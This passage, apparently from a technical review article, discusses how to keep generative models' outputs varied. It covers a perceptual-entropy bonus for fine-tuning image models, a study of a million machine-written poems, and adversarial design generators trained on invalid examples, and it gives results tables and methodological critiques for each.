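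The evidence for text-to-image models consists of pictures. When prompted for an underwater painting, Stable Diffusion XL mostly produced coral reefs and fish, but with the bonus it also produced divers, vehicles and caves. "Imagination" here means more variety than the data, as measured by a particular embedding, so a different embedding could rate the same pictures as no more varied than the data.

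### Where to measure variety

An entropy bonus can fail completely if it measures variety in the wrong space. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied flow-based image models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. During reinforcement learning, the network predicts the mean of each step, and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a fixed strength. For a step with d dimensions and noise variance s², the entropy is

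(d/2) · (1 + ln(2πs²))

This formula doesn't depend on the network. Suppose the starting points have a variance of 1 and a step adds noise with a variance of 0.01. The results have a variance of 1.01 if the network leaves the starting points where they are, but only 0.01 if it moves them all to 0. The entropy of the step is the same in both cases, so a bonus for this entropy can't discourage the collapse.

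Tan and colleagues instead measure perceptual entropy, which is how far the noise in each step moves the image in the embedding of an image-recognition or preference model. They fine-tuned the image model FLUX.dev to raise its PickScore, a network's prediction of which images people prefer, and then generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The variety scores below use DINO embeddings, so they don't depend on PickScore's.

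| | PickScore | Mean distance | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.226 | 0.70 | 5.14 |
| Reward only | 0.243 | 0.54 | 2.82 |
| With entropy bonus in the model's latent space | 0.240 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| With entropy bonus in PickScore's embedding | 0.239 | 0.69 | 4.52 |
| Perceptual entropy as part of the reward | 0.235 | 0.78 | 6.41 |

The bonus in latent space did not help preserve variety, while the bonus in the embedding preserved most of it at nearly the same PickScore. Adding perceptual entropy to the reward, at the larger weight tested, made the images more varied than before fine-tuning but reduced the gain in PickScore by about half.

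In a blind comparison, 20 students and researchers made 100 judgments between sets of images from the perceptual-entropy method and from reward-only training. They found the perceptual-entropy set more diverse in 82% of cases and had no preference in 10%. On quality, 38% of judgments favoured the perceptual-entropy set and 43% favoured reward-only training.

The reward caused this collapse, so the study isn't evidence against likelihood losses. But the same measurement problem can arise with text. For example, a bonus for varied wording would have rewarded the Olmo 3 stories even as their content became more alike.

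### A million poems

A new loss may be unnecessary if a model can already produce the desired outputs but rarely does. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Language Models are Lazy Poets* that this is true of poetry. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models each write a prompt for every combination. Sixteen open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the prompts, producing about 1.1 million poems.

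The poems were repetitive. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Matthews and Hamilton also compared pairs of poems by the same model in the same form and on the same topic, dividing the number of content words the two poems shared by the number of distinct content words across both. The average ratio was highest for haiku, at 0.159, and lowest for couplets, at 0.082.

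But the models also used many rare words and rhymes. Counting only line endings at most two lines apart, each model rhymed 3,794 to 6,929 different words in 9,817 to 20,077 different pairs. Larger models had more rhymes. The table shows what share of the total use the most common 1% accounted for.

| | Models | Published human poems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% of rhyming pairs | 30.7–49.8% | 11.9% |
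| Top 1% of content words | 46.3–61.5% | 24.9% |

The comparison with human poets exaggerates the difference. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words and tends to cover more of the text. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, while the human collection has 1,442, and its forms and topics aren't balanced in the same way. A better comparison would use the same number of poems, with matching forms and topics.

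The conclusion that novel poems are available but rarely sampled has a more basic problem. Each model answered each prompt only once, so much of the variety may come from the 70,680 prompts. A model that always gave the same poem for a given prompt could still use thousands of rhymes across all the prompts. The study shows that the models can produce many rhymes, but not that repeating one prompt will ever produce them.

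Not all of the rare words are signs of creativity, since some that only one family of models used are French words or processing errors such as "unwavsystem". Matthews and Hamilton didn't assess the poems' quality or whether they followed the requested form. They tested only English poetry, using each model's default sampling settings.

The advice to ask for something unusual fits the success of Gacha Decoding, where a random choice of setting or narrator makes each request more specific. Without such help, rare outputs can be impractical to obtain. If a kind of poem has a probability of 0.1%, a user needs about 693 samples for an even chance of seeing one. A loss or sampling method that raises this probability could be useful even if it doesn't teach the model anything new.

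### Variety with a validity check

Some outputs are rare because they are bad, and an entropy bonus can reward these as much as novel ones. A fidelity term limits this only indirectly, by penalizing outputs to which the original generator assigned low probability. A test generator can check its outputs by running the program on them, but many other generators have no such check.

Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023), in *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, used examples of invalid designs to train adversarial networks, a now-dated type of model, to design objects such as bicycle frames. The discriminator sorts designs into three classes (valid, invalid and generated), and the generator learns to make designs that the discriminator classifies as valid. An earlier method put invalid and generated designs in the same class.

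Pressure towards validity can itself reduce diversity, because a cautious generator stays away from the boundary between valid and invalid designs. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore added a diversity loss for each batch of B designs,

−(1/B) · ln det S

where S is the table of similarities between them. For two designs with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². The loss is 0.14 if s is 0.5 and 0.83 if s is 0.9, and it goes to infinity as the designs become identical.

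Training on examples of invalid designs greatly reduced invalid outputs in a simple two-dimensional test. Without the diversity loss, a generator trained on 16,000 valid points produced 11.9% invalid points, compared with 2.0% for one trained on only 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points. Adding the diversity loss improved coverage of the data, but increasing its weight also produced more invalid points.

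They then tested 12 engineering tasks, with seven training runs each. The table shows four of these tasks. The diversity score is based on the same formula as the loss, so lower values mean more diversity.

| | Ordinary network: invalid | Diversity score | Earlier method: invalid | Diversity score | Three classes and diversity loss: invalid | Diversity score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
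| Gearboxes | 0.33% | 5.32 | 0.02% | 5.89 | 0.07% | 4.56 |
| Car bodies | 4.78% | 0.54 | 1.92% | 1.12 | 3.84% | 0.36 |
| Bicycle frames | 4.77% | 3.17 | 2.85% | 3.06 | 5.46% | 1.28 |
| Ship hulls | 93.97% | 11.06 | 93.54% | 11.09 | 92.05% | 11.05 |

The full method was significantly more diverse than the ordinary network on eight tasks and produced significantly fewer invalid designs on eight. The earlier method had the lowest share of invalid designs on eight tasks but was usually less diverse than the full method.

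The diversity results follow partly from the training setup, because only the full method was trained on the quantity that the diversity score measures. A separate measure of similarity to the data rose from 0.681 to 0.731 for bicycle frames but fell from 0.955 to 0.850 for welded beams, where the diversity loss may have pushed the designs beyond the variety of the data.

For ship hulls, even the full method needed about 13 attempts to produce one valid design, compared with about 17 for the ordinary network. Since 92% of the full method's designs were invalid, a diversity score for all of them mostly measures variety among invalid designs.
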